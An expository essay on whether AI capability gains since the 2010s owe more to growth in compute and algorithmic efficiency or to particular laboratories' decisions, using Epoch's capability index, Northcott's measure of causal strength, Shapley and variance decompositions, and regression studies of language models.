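# Compute trends or laboratory decisions: what caused the progress of AI capabilities

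## The question and the quantities involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since the early 2010s, and researchers disagree about why. Some point to trends, since the computing power that developers spend on training has grown along a fairly regular curve and their methods have become steadily more efficient. Others point to decisions, because an organisation had to agree to pay for each system and particular people chose how to build it. Economists, historians and forecasters have all tried to weigh the two explanations, using tools that range from regression to interviews.

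GPT-4, a language model that the American AI company OpenAI released in March 2023, illustrates the disagreement. On one account, it came in 2023 because chips had become cheap enough for several companies to attempt a training run of that size, and if OpenAI had held back, another would have gone ahead before long. On the other, it came because particular people chose to train it. Rivals could buy much the same chips but did not produce a GPT-4, because nobody there had decided to commit as much to one very large language model.

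The record partly supports both explanations. For about a year, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes it as an outlier at launch, and a year is a long time for well-funded rivals to take to catch up. But they did catch up, and since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

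### Training, compute and algorithms

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word or word-fragment that might come next. It uses a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. The training software feeds in a piece of text, compares the prediction with the word that actually followed, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that word more likely. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further, for instance on human ratings of its answers or through practice on specialised tasks. The result is a list of parameter values, which they can copy as often as they like. Running the finished model is called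 inference, and it uses computing power every time, whereas training is done once.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip when the paper appeared, cost about $30,000 and could perform roughly 3 × 10²² operations in a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one H100 more than 300 years, or about 4,000 of them a month, even if no chip were ever idle.

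Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods or data that gives the same performance for less training compute. Suppose a developer needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 60% on some test, and a new training method reaches 60% with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2, because without it the developer would have to double the compute to match its effect. If another innovation has a gain of 3, and the two do not interfere with each other, the combined gain is 6.

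Effective compute puts chips and methods on one scale. It is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a stated baseline, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with both innovations counts as 6 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP by the standard of the old method. *GATE* writes H(t) for the operations per year that a dollar of hardware buys at time t, and S(t) for the number of effective FLOP that one real FLOP is worth. The dollar cost of one effective FLOP per year is then

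1 / (H(t) · S(t)),

and doubling either term halves the price. The two are not quite interchangeable, though. Better software makes every installed chip more productive at once, while better hardware helps only those who buy new chips.

How fast methods improve is much less certain than the formula implies. The earlier studies that *GATE* draws on found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months, a factor of about 1.7 to 2.5 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of a factor of 6 a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The rate is hard to estimate partly because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the data seldom show one changing without the other.

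A deeper problem with effective compute, which Epoch AI acknowledges, is that it reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension. Some innovations may help little in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. The compute-equivalent gain of such an innovation has no single value. Because the large benefit requires both the idea and the chips, it makes little sense to divide it between them.

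Training compute also leaves out the compute used at inference. A developer can let a model work longer on each question, or generate many answers and pick the best. In *GATE*, a model with training compute C and an inference multiplier ι has the capability of one with training compute C · ι^(1/m), where m is between about 1 and 2. If m is 2, a hundredfold increase in inference compute has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute. This substitution works for a few orders of magnitude at most, but it matters for "reasoning" models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 and which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

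### The record to explain

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks with a score, is a poor instrument for measuring long-run progress. Early models all score near zero on a hard one, and a few years later every good model scores near 100%. The ECI gets round this by stitching many benchmarks together. Its central equation, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, is

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b]),

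where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b the benchmark's slope, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope governs how fast scores move around that point. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a model has to gain only about 13 ECI points to go from an expected 20% to 80%; on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with the same difficulty value, it has to gain about 35. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from the scores alone.

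Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so the 150 in the table below is a convention. Scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another. The first four values come from Epoch AI's table of September 2026, and the last two come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), published in *The Epoch Brief* in November.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI |
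|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 174 |

The best score rose by about 48 points in under four years. Epoch AI noted that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. By that conversion, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 corresponds to nearly five doublings.

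Small differences on the index are unreliable. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the 0.3 points by which Claude 3 Opus outscored it are well within the noise. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166, three points below its November value. The new statistical method cannot handle perfect scores, so Epoch AI trims them to 99.9%, and Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. Any distortion would presumably be worst among the strongest models, since they get most of the perfect scores. None of these problems comes close to accounting for the 48 points.

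Epoch AI calculates the index without using a model's training compute, release date or developer. This is the index's most useful property for a question about causes, because it means that any link between capability and compute in the scores is not built into the calculation. On an earlier version of the scale, Ho and colleagues found that capability grew roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and that the frontier (the best models at each date) rose roughly in a straight line with time.

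### Two traditions of explanation

The trend view predicts those straight lines. Epoch AI credits the roboticist Hans Moravec, writing in 1976, as one inspiration for the central assumption of *GATE*, that machines can take over more human tasks as more computing power becomes available. It groups him with I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, who also expected large breakthroughs once raw computing power neared certain thresholds. Someone who believes this can use a chart of hardware prices to estimate when a capability will arrive, without knowing which laboratories are working on it.

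The best-known modern argument for the importance of compute is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton writes that researchers who want results soon tend to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps in the short term. But he argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and by a wide margin. According to Epoch AI, this view is confirmed by later work on scaling laws, which are simple formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it.

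Sutton's thesis, however, covers seventy years of research, and it is not obvious how much it explains about any single year. It could be entirely right and still leave open whether GPT-4 should have been expected in 2023 or 2026. Sutton also assumes that somebody will adopt the general methods and pay for the computation. *GATE* makes the same assumption formally by having a single "social planner" choose all investment to maximise the value of consumption over time. Epoch AI chose this design to avoid arbitrary assumptions about market structure, which is reasonable in a growth model. But because the model has one ideal investor and no laboratories, it cannot be used to test whether laboratories matter.

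Laboratory histories start with people and their decisions. A typical example is *Genius Makers* (2021) by the journalist Cade Metz, whose subtitle makes a causal claim by crediting "the mavericks who brought AI to Google, Facebook, and the world". Books of this kind use interviews and documents to follow founders and researchers through moments when events might have gone differently. They describe who kept believing in neural networks while they were out of fashion, who hired whom, and who persuaded a board to spend the money. No regression on compute contains this evidence, which can explain why a particular company built a particular system when a price curve cannot.

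Histories of AI laboratories mostly cover people whose bets succeeded, and they seldom establish what others would have done in those people's absence. The trend view can obscure the fact that compute grew because people approved the purchases. Historians and economists can agree that compute grew steadily and that particular people built GPT-4. They disagree about what would have happened if those people had been absent or had made different decisions.

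### Four different outcomes

Part of the dispute comes from conflating several outcomes that one might want to explain. One is that a capability arrives at all. The argument that progress is inevitable is most persuasive for this outcome. It is hard to construct a plausible history in which nobody ever reaches GPT-4's level of performance, because either every capable developer would have to give up or some obstacle would have to stop them all.

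If GPT-4 is removed from the record and everything else stays the same, the first model at its level is Claude 3 Opus, released eleven months later. OpenAI's absence could have delayed the capability by more or less than this observed lag. Rivals had seen GPT-4 and knew that such a model was possible and that customers would pay for it, so without it they might have taken longer. But OpenAI's researchers and chips might have gone to a competitor, which would have shortened the delay.

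When several groups are close together, a small event can decide which one reaches a given capability level first. The median leader stays at the top of the index for seven weeks, so a postponed launch or a failed training run is enough to change who leads, while the top score hardly changes.

The form a capability takes is the outcome people most often forget, and it shows a developer's choices most clearly. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability would predict, and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. They treat this as weak evidence that the two companies had different aims. Lee's figures show a similar split at the frontier. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Form also includes whether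 a developer publishes a model's parameters or sells access to it, which capability scores don't measure.

One can therefore believe without contradiction that GPT-4's capabilities were bound to come and that a few people at OpenAI determined the year, the company and the product.

### Who needs an answer

Forecasters need to know what caused past progress because extrapolation assumes that the same causes will continue. Ho and colleagues extended their trend line three years, to October 2028, but called the result naive because growth in training compute might slow or AI systems might begin to speed up research. They also found that the same method, applied in September 2024, would have produced a forecast somewhat too low for the following year, probably because reasoning models were just arriving. Forecasters who think such innovations arrive at a regular rate can treat them as part of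 the trend, but those who think they depend on what a few laboratories decide to try should forecast a much wider range of outcomes.

Policymakers who consider limits on compute face a version of the same problem. If a rule forbade training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and methods improved sixfold a year, then after two years a developer could achieve within the limit what used to take 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the lowest rate in the range that Ho and colleagues give, developers could achieve no more within the limit than before; at the highest, they could achieve after two years what used to take 2,500 times as much compute as the limit allows. Scale-dependent innovations make it doubtful, however, that methods would keep improving at the old rate if nobody could test them at full scale.

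The answer also matters to people who work in a laboratory or have influence over one and wonder whether its restraint would change anything. If a rival would release an equivalent system seven weeks later, holding back would mainly change who is first and perhaps what form the system takes, but if the rival would need a year, it would delay such a system by a year. The seven-week figure alone doesn't show how long a rival would take if the leader held back, because it comes from a period when the leaders did release their models and everyone else could study them, test against them and try to beat them.

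## How causal weight is measured when causes work together

A laboratory that wonders whether its restraint would change anything has to compare a world in which it releases a system with a world in which it does not. The philosopher Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, builds a general measure on comparisons of this kind. He defines the strength of a cause C with respect to an effect E as

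E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W).

E is the level of the effect. C₁ is the cause at its actual level, and C₀ is the contrast case, a specific alternative to C₁. W is the background, which includes everything else that influences the effect. W appears in both terms so that only the cause differs between them, as in a controlled experiment. If a gust of wind blows up just as someone kicks a ball, the ball's acceleration reflects both the wind and the kick, so it can't be used to measure the strength of the kick alone.

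When an effect either happens or doesn't, E is its probability. For example, one could ask how much OpenAI's decision to train GPT-4 raised the probability that such a model would exist by the end of 2023. Northcott admits that the probability of a single event is problematic, since it depends on which other events one treats as similar, but he argues that biologists rely on such probabilities all the time and that historians are not obviously in a worse position to do so.

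### One cause, several strengths

Imagine a test on which a developer's score depends on its compute and its algorithms, as follows.

| | Old algorithms | New algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 10 | 20 |
| New compute | 40 | 80 |

The developer has both improvements and scores 80, which is 70 more than before. Without the new compute it would have scored 20, so the strength of compute is 80 − 20 = 60. Without the new algorithms it would have scored 40, so the strength of algorithms is 80 − 40 = 40.

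These values hold only against the actual background conditions. For a developer that still uses the old algorithms, the same new chips raise the score from 10 to 40, a strength of 30. For one that still has the old chips, the new algorithms add only 10. Northcott gives the example of a match, which is a strong cause of light where there is oxygen but not a cause at all without it.

The contrast case matters just as much. Instead of comparing the new compute with the old, we could compare it with half as many new chips. Suppose the developer would have scored 65 with those. The strength of compute is then only 15, and algorithms, at 40, look like the larger cause. Northcott compares this with a substitution in a team sport, where the difference a new player makes depends on who leaves the field. Similarly, a laboratory's decision to order chips has a large effect if the chips would otherwise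 have stood idle, and perhaps a very small one if a rival would have bought them.

Causal strength has a definite value once someone has fixed the cause, the effect and the contrast case, much as a train's velocity is definite once one has said what it is relative to. The inquirer makes these choices, guided by interests and sometimes values. For example, a person who asks what sanctions did to Iraq may compare them with weaker sanctions, with development aid or with war. But causal strength is not a matter of taste, because the inquirer does not choose the actual background or the actual score.

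That value can be hard to determine. The developer can observe the 80, whereas the 20 describes something that did not happen. A laboratory could estimate it by training the new algorithms on the old budget, but nobody can rerun 2023 without OpenAI. Northcott accepts that where we cannot evaluate the counterfactual, we cannot evaluate the strength either, but he insists that a quantity can have a value even if it is hard to know.

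The definition also requires some knowledge of how the causes affect each other. W covers only the conditions at the time of the cause, not its later effects. Suppose the developer found its new algorithms only because the new chips let its researchers run more trials. Without the chips, it would have had neither improvement and would have scored 10, so the strength of compute is 70. The strength of algorithms is still 40, because the chips were already in place when the researchers made their discovery. The four scores are the same whether or not the chips led to the algorithms, so the strength of compute can't be determined from the table alone.

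### Why the strengths exceed the gain

Removing compute lowers the score by 60 points, and removing algorithms lowers it by 40. These losses total 100 points, which is more than the gain of 70 from both improvements and more than the whole score of 80. Added alone, compute raises the score by 30 points and algorithms raise it by 10, for a total of only 40. Both totals differ from 70 because of non-additive interaction, which means that the joint effect of two causes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Here the interaction is 70 − 30 − 10 = 30 points, which the developer gets only if it has both improvements.

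Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, gives a hypothetical example with the same structure. White workers earn 3 units without a college education and 7 with one, while black workers earn 2 and 3. For a white graduate, college makes a difference of 4 and so does race. These add up to 8, more than the 7 the graduate earns. Northcott sees no contradiction, because neither difference alone exceeds the total. He argues that it is a mistake to imagine a "fixed pie" of causal credit that the causes must share. Several causes can each account for most of the same outcome, and it is also possible that none of them does.

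*Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott, 2008) also expresses a strength as a proportion of the whole effect, dividing the difference by the actual level, E(C₁ & W). In the example, this gives compute a relative strength of 60/80, or 75%, and algorithms 50%. These percentages are correct, but they do not divide the effect into shares, and a reader who sees only one could easily mistake it for a share.

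A traditional objection is that the result depends on the order in which one removes the causes. If we remove compute first, the score falls by 60, and removing algorithms next lowers it by only another 10. If we remove algorithms first, the score falls by 40, and removing compute next lowers it by another 30. Compute therefore accounts for 86% of the gain in the first order but only 43% in the second, where algorithms are the larger cause. Since the order is arbitrary, the result seems arbitrary too.

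Northcott answers that the objection assumes each cause has a single strength. Compute has a strength of 60 where the new algorithms are present and 30 where they are absent. The algorithms have a strength of 40 where compute is present and 10 where it is absent. Each order of removal picks out two of these four values. All four are correct for their own backgrounds, and neither cause has priority over the other. The answer works, but it does not give the percentage of the progress that came from compute.

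### Two ways to divide the gain

People who want shares that add up to 100% need a further rule. A common one is the Shapley decomposition, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, which averages what each factor adds over all the orders in which one could add the factors. With two factors there are two orders:

- Compute first: compute adds 30, then algorithms add 40.
- Algorithms first: algorithms add 10, then compute adds 60.

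The average for compute is (30 + 60)/2 = 45, and for algorithms (40 + 10)/2 = 25. These now sum to 70, so the shares are 64% and 36%. Each average equals what the factor adds alone plus half of the 30-point interaction.

The halving is a convention that the four scores don't require. It treats both orders as equally relevant, even if the chips in fact came years before the algorithms. The shares also depend on how one lists the factors. Suppose the "new algorithms" consist of a new network design and a new way of preparing data, and neither has any effect without the other. There are now three factors and six orders. Compute adds 60 in the two orders where it comes last and 30 in the other four, so its average falls to 40, or 57% of the gain. The design and the data method get 15 each. Splitting the algorithms into two factors thus lowers compute's average by 5 points, although the scores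 are the same.

One could instead leave the interaction undivided, crediting 30 to compute, 10 to algorithms and 30 to the two together. Northcott rejects this too, because the joint share depends on which causes one singles out. In the three-factor version, for example, the design and the data method each add nothing alone, so the joint share grows from 30 to 40.

Logarithms offer another route. In the table, new compute multiplies the score by 4 whichever algorithms the developer uses, and new algorithms multiply it by 2 whichever chips it has. The whole gain is a factor of 8, and

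log 8 = log 4 + log 2.

On a logarithmic scale, compute's share is log 4 / log 8, or 67%, and the share of algorithms is 33%. The two causes don't interact on this scale, so their order doesn't matter and there is no remainder to divide by convention. Northcott's definition allows the change of scale, since anyone interested in ratios can apply the same formula to the logarithm of the effect. Whether two causes interact therefore depends partly on how one measures the outcome.

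The method assumes that ratios of scores are meaningful and that the factors multiply. The ECI fails the first condition because its zero point is set by convention. If we add 100 to every score in the table, the differences stay the same, but new compute now multiplies the score by 1.27 with the old algorithms and by 1.5 with the new ones. Innovations whose benefits depend on scale violate the second condition. If the new algorithms worked so much better on a large compute budget that the developer scored 160 with both, new compute would multiply the score by 4 with the old algorithms and by 8 with the new ones. The two factors would then interact even after we took logarithms of the scores.

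Neither set of shares gives the score the developer would have reached without one of the factors. Subtracting compute's Shapley part from 80 leaves 35, and subtracting 67% of the 70-point gain leaves about 33, but the score without the new compute is 20. The logarithmic method's factor of 4 does give the right answer, because 80/4 = 20. That factor is a causal strength on a logarithmic scale, and converting it to a percentage discards it. Compute's share would also be 67% if compute had multiplied performance by 100 and algorithms had multiplied it by 10.

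### Small causes and thresholds

The weight of a cause depends on how much the effect would change without it, not on the cause's size, even when one cause is a cluster of chips that costs billions and the other is an idea that a few people had. Northcott uses the battle of Waterloo to show this. The British fought Napoleon's army to a standstill, and then the Prussians arrived. He assumes that neither ally could have won alone. Let E be 1 if Napoleon loses and 0 if he doesn't. Taking away either one of the armies lowers E from 1 to 0, so each has a strength of 1. This would still be true if the British had had ten times as many men, as long as they still couldn't have won without the Prussians.

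A cause is large or small only in relation to some effect, and the number of soldiers does matter for other effects. If the question is how many French soldiers died, the larger army probably has the greater causal strength. Northcott thinks we are misled because soldiers are so easy to count in a common unit, and the same could be said of dollars.

The example behaves in the same way if the outcome is a threshold. Suppose customers will pay for a model only if it scores at least 50. The developer would score only 20 without the new compute and 40 without the new algorithms, so each has the full strength of 1. If the threshold is 30, compute still has a strength of 1, but algorithms have a strength of 0 because the new compute alone is enough. If the threshold is 15, both strengths are 0 because either improvement alone is enough, although a developer with neither would fail. Compute and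 algorithms may therefore have quite different weights in explaining a quantity such as the ECI, but equal weight or none in explaining whether anyone builds a commercially useful model.

### Shares of variance

Researchers with data on many cases often ask how much of the variation among those cases is associated with each factor. The standard tool, analysis of variance (ANOVA), measures how far the average score for each level of a factor lies from the overall average, squares these distances and compares the totals. People readily interpret the resulting shares as causal strengths.

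Biologists had used analysis of variance (ANOVA) to estimate the contributions of genes and environment, and some concluded that a trait with a large genetic share must be hard to change. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) explains why this doesn't follow. Such an analysis is local, meaning that its results depend on which genes and environments happen to occur in the population. Even if genes accounted for all the current variation in a trait, a simple change of environment could still alter the trait completely.

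The four scores show how this happens. In a sample with one model from each cell, compute accounts for 70% of the variance, algorithms for 22% and their interaction for 8%. In a sample where every developer has the new compute and half have the new algorithms, the scores are 40 and 80, and algorithms account for all of the variance. Yet if a government confiscated the new chips, scores would fall by 30 or 60 points, depending on the developer's algorithms. If a sample contains only old models with neither improvement and recent models with both, every score is 10 or 80, and the data give no basis for dividing the variance between compute and algorithms.

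Lewontin adds that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation, as happens in the example. In the sample with one model per cell, the variance is about 719. If every developer adopts the new algorithms and half have the new compute, the scores are 20 and 80, and the variance rises to 900 because differences in compute have a larger effect on scores with the new algorithms.

Lewontin wants to use the "norm of reaction" instead, a table or curve that gives the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The four-cell table is a very small example. He allows that shares of variance correspond to causes when effects simply add, but thinks people assume additivity much more often than they find it. As evidence, he plots earlier data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures. The curves for different genetic types cross repeatedly, so a type that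 does well at one temperature may do badly at another.

Northcott extends the criticism to practical decisions. In his invented data, plants reach average heights of 80, 50 and 20 with expensive, average and cheap fertilizer, and 55, 50 and 45 with three breeds. ANOVA gives fertilizer a score of 5,400 and breed a score of 150. But a farmer who starts with equal amounts of each fertilizer and each breed has to compare the particular changes available. Raising the proportion of expensive fertilizer from a third to 40%, and using 30% of each of the others, adds 3 units to the average height. Planting only the best breed adds 5, so the farmer should change the breed even though fertilizer has the higher score.

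Leading laboratories can all buy similar chips in a given year, so differences in method will tend to account for much of the variation in their performance that year. Over a decade in which compute grew enormously, compute will account for far more of the variation. Both results could be accurate, but neither would show how a cut in compute would affect performance. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, adds that observing a difference in a trait between plant varieties does not identify the measurable genetic factors responsible, a difficulty he thinks Lewontin's own examples obscure. Similarly, an effect that a statistician labels "algorithms" may be no more than the difference between two release years.

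### Whether interacting causes can be apportioned at all

Lewontin also makes the more radical claim that we cannot assign quantities to the causes of a single event when those causes interact. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, he thinks it absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick.

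In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, the philosopher Sober (2010) argues that asking how much each cause contributes makes sense only if the causes are commensurable in the way they produce their effects. In his example from physics, it makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because one law gives the force that mass produces and another gives the force that charge produces.

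Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, argues that commensurability is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing the weights of causes. It is not sufficient because both armies at Waterloo consisted of soldiers, yet counting them did not give the armies' strengths. It is not necessary because we can compare how many metres lower the wall would be with a slower man at the mortar and with a slower bricklayer.

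Northcott also argues that apportioning seems meaningless because each cause is compared with its total absence. A plant without genes has no height, and neither does a plant without an environment, so by this comparison each cause has a strength equal to the plant's whole height. Similarly, a developer with no chips or no training method would presumably score 0, so compute and algorithms would each have a strength of 80, which is true but useless. The tie disappears when each cause is compared with an alternative that somebody might really have faced, such as last year's chips or last year's methods.

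In this example, Lewontin is right that the 80 points don't consist of one part that belongs to the chips and another that belongs to the algorithms. The splits of 45 and 25 or 67% and 33% come from rules that people add. But he is wrong if he means that no quantities are available, because the losses of 60 and 40 are definite.

Effective compute seems to meet Sober's condition, because it measures chips and algorithms in a common unit. Suppose the new chips provide 16 times as much compute as the old ones, and the score grows with the square root of compute. New algorithms that double the score then have a compute-equivalent gain of 4. Together, the chips and algorithms raise effective compute 64-fold, and compute supplies two thirds of that rise on a logarithmic scale. With a scale-dependent innovation, however, this share again depends on the training budget at which the analyst measures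 the gain, whereas how much the developer would lose without the new chips does not.

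## Statistical decompositions of model performance

Nobody has a complete table of scores for real AI systems, because developers don't train every combination of old and new chips with old and new methods. Researchers do have long lists of models, with a score, a release date, a developer and an estimate of training compute for each. To fill in the missing combinations they use regression, which finds the formula that best predicts one column of such a list from the others. In its simplest form, the formula is

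performance = constant + k · ln(training compute) + b · (release year) + remainder.

The coefficient k is the gain from more compute among models of the same age. The coefficient b is the gain per year among models with the same compute, and researchers usually interpret it as algorithmic progress. On that interpretation, a year of better methods improves performance as much as multiplying training compute by e^(b/k). If k and b are both 0.2, for instance, a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7.

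The rate of algorithmic progress is a ratio, so any error in k distorts it. If the estimate of k is too low, it understates the contribution of compute and overstates that of algorithms. Release year is also only a proxy for the quality of methods, which nobody can measure directly. Cleaner training data or training aimed at the benchmark would also raise b.

### From chess programs to language models

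*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses records from chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance in these fields. In chess, where the records run from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. Other factors, including algorithmic improvement "independent of computing power", account for the remaining 12%.

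Better algorithms probably contributed more than 12% of the progress in chess. The computing power that chess programs used grew by 38% a year for six decades while their algorithms were also improving, so fitting a line to ratings against computing power counts much of the algorithms' effect as an effect of computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern program, running on an ordinary 1994 computer, would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue needed vastly more computing power to reach that level a few years later.

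*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) includes the release year in its equation. For programs that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, it estimates coefficients of 0.159 for the year and 0.154 for the logarithm of compute. The ratio is about 1.03, so a year of better methods was equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 2.8. The paper reports that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

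Erdil and Besiroglu then used a Shapley decomposition to divide the gains between pairs of models. Between AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the deep-learning boom, and the later ResNet50, they attributed 65% of the gain to algorithms and 35% to compute. Between AlexNet and ViT-H/14, a much larger model, they attributed 44% each to algorithms and compute and 12% to additional data. Both splits use the same fitted equation and differ only because the later model is different. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against measuring progress by the compute needed to reach one fixed accuracy. Algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy, because old methods can reach it with a little more compute, and look responsible for almost all the progress if it is hard, because old methods might never reach it.

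For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a measure called loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word-fragment of a text. They started from a scaling law,

L = A / N^α + B / D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data, while A, B, α and β are constants to estimate. They let each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year, and fitted the result to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

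If the rate of algorithmic progress estimated by Ho and colleagues held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which is 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation, and they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which re-examines the figure, argues that larger training runs may have caused much of the measured gain.

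Their Shapley decomposition attributes less to algorithms than the 58% suggests. It assigns 60–95% of the improvement to compute, in the form of larger models and more data, and 5–40% to algorithms. The algorithms' share is 41% for the step from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 7% from a 2018 transformer (the network design that nearly all language models now use) to GPT-3. The 58% is a share of the growth in effective compute over a whole period, whereas the Shapley shares divide the improvement in prediction from one particular model to another, and some of these models were exceptionally large for their time.

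The estimate of 8.4 months is also less reliable than its interval implies. The yearly coefficients are 0.004 for parameters and 0.036 for data, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, although their combined effect is. Dividing each by its scaling exponent (0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data) gives annual rates of 0.06 and 0.9, so nearly all of the estimated progress comes from the data term, which is a ratio of two small, uncertain numbers.

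### Adding the developer

None of these equations has a term for the organisation that built the model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, added one. Their data cover 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They corrected the scores for random guessing and estimated

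ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c · log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε.

Here y is the score as a proportion and c is training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of y, which is 0 for a score of 50% and rises without limit as the score approaches 100%. The term δ depends only on which of three periods a model dates from, and represents progress that all developers share. The term ν depends only on the developer, and represents its "secret sauce", such as private data or better engineering. The term ε is the effect of the individual model, which covers whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

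The estimate of β_c is 0.789, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.789, which would take a model from 50% to 69% or from 80% to 90%. Mertens and colleagues convert every other effect into a multiple of compute, called its compute-equivalent gain. For shared progress this gain is 10^(δ/β_c), and the formulas for developers and individual models are analogous. The table shows the conversion for some of their coefficients. Developer effects are relative to a group of small developers, and the standard error indicates how far an estimate is likely to be off.

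| Effect | Coefficient | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared progress, first to last period | 0.692 | 0.128 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10.5 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60.5 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |

Using the methods of early 2023 to match the models of late 2024 would thus have taken 7.5 times as much compute. All of this shared progress had apparently happened by the middle period, whose coefficient is 0.702, with none in the following year. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that three broad periods track changes in methods only crudely.

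The estimated differences between developers are large, but the most precise estimates are not for the companies that led the field. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the standard error is nearly as large as the effect, so the regression can't rule out that they used compute no better than small developers did. The large differences may also partly reflect compute that the data omit. Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models" as part of a developer's technology. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, the teacher, and the small model looks efficient because its training compute excludes the teacher's.

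Models from the same developer differ in efficiency almost as much as developers do. After the regression allows for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes) as reasons. If so, a typical developer had no formula that worked reliably for every model. But ε also contains every error in the compute estimates, so it's impossible to tell from the regression how much of the factor of 41 is a real difference in efficiency.

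### Several answers from one dataset

Compute explains 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models. Developer effects explain roughly half as much, shared progress explains only a few percent, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45%. As in Lewontin's analysis of genes and environments, these shares depend on how much each factor varies in the sample. Shared progress explains little partly because the sample spans only two and a half years, whereas a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th.

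The numbers are quite different for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in their last. These figures are the basis for their headline claim that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

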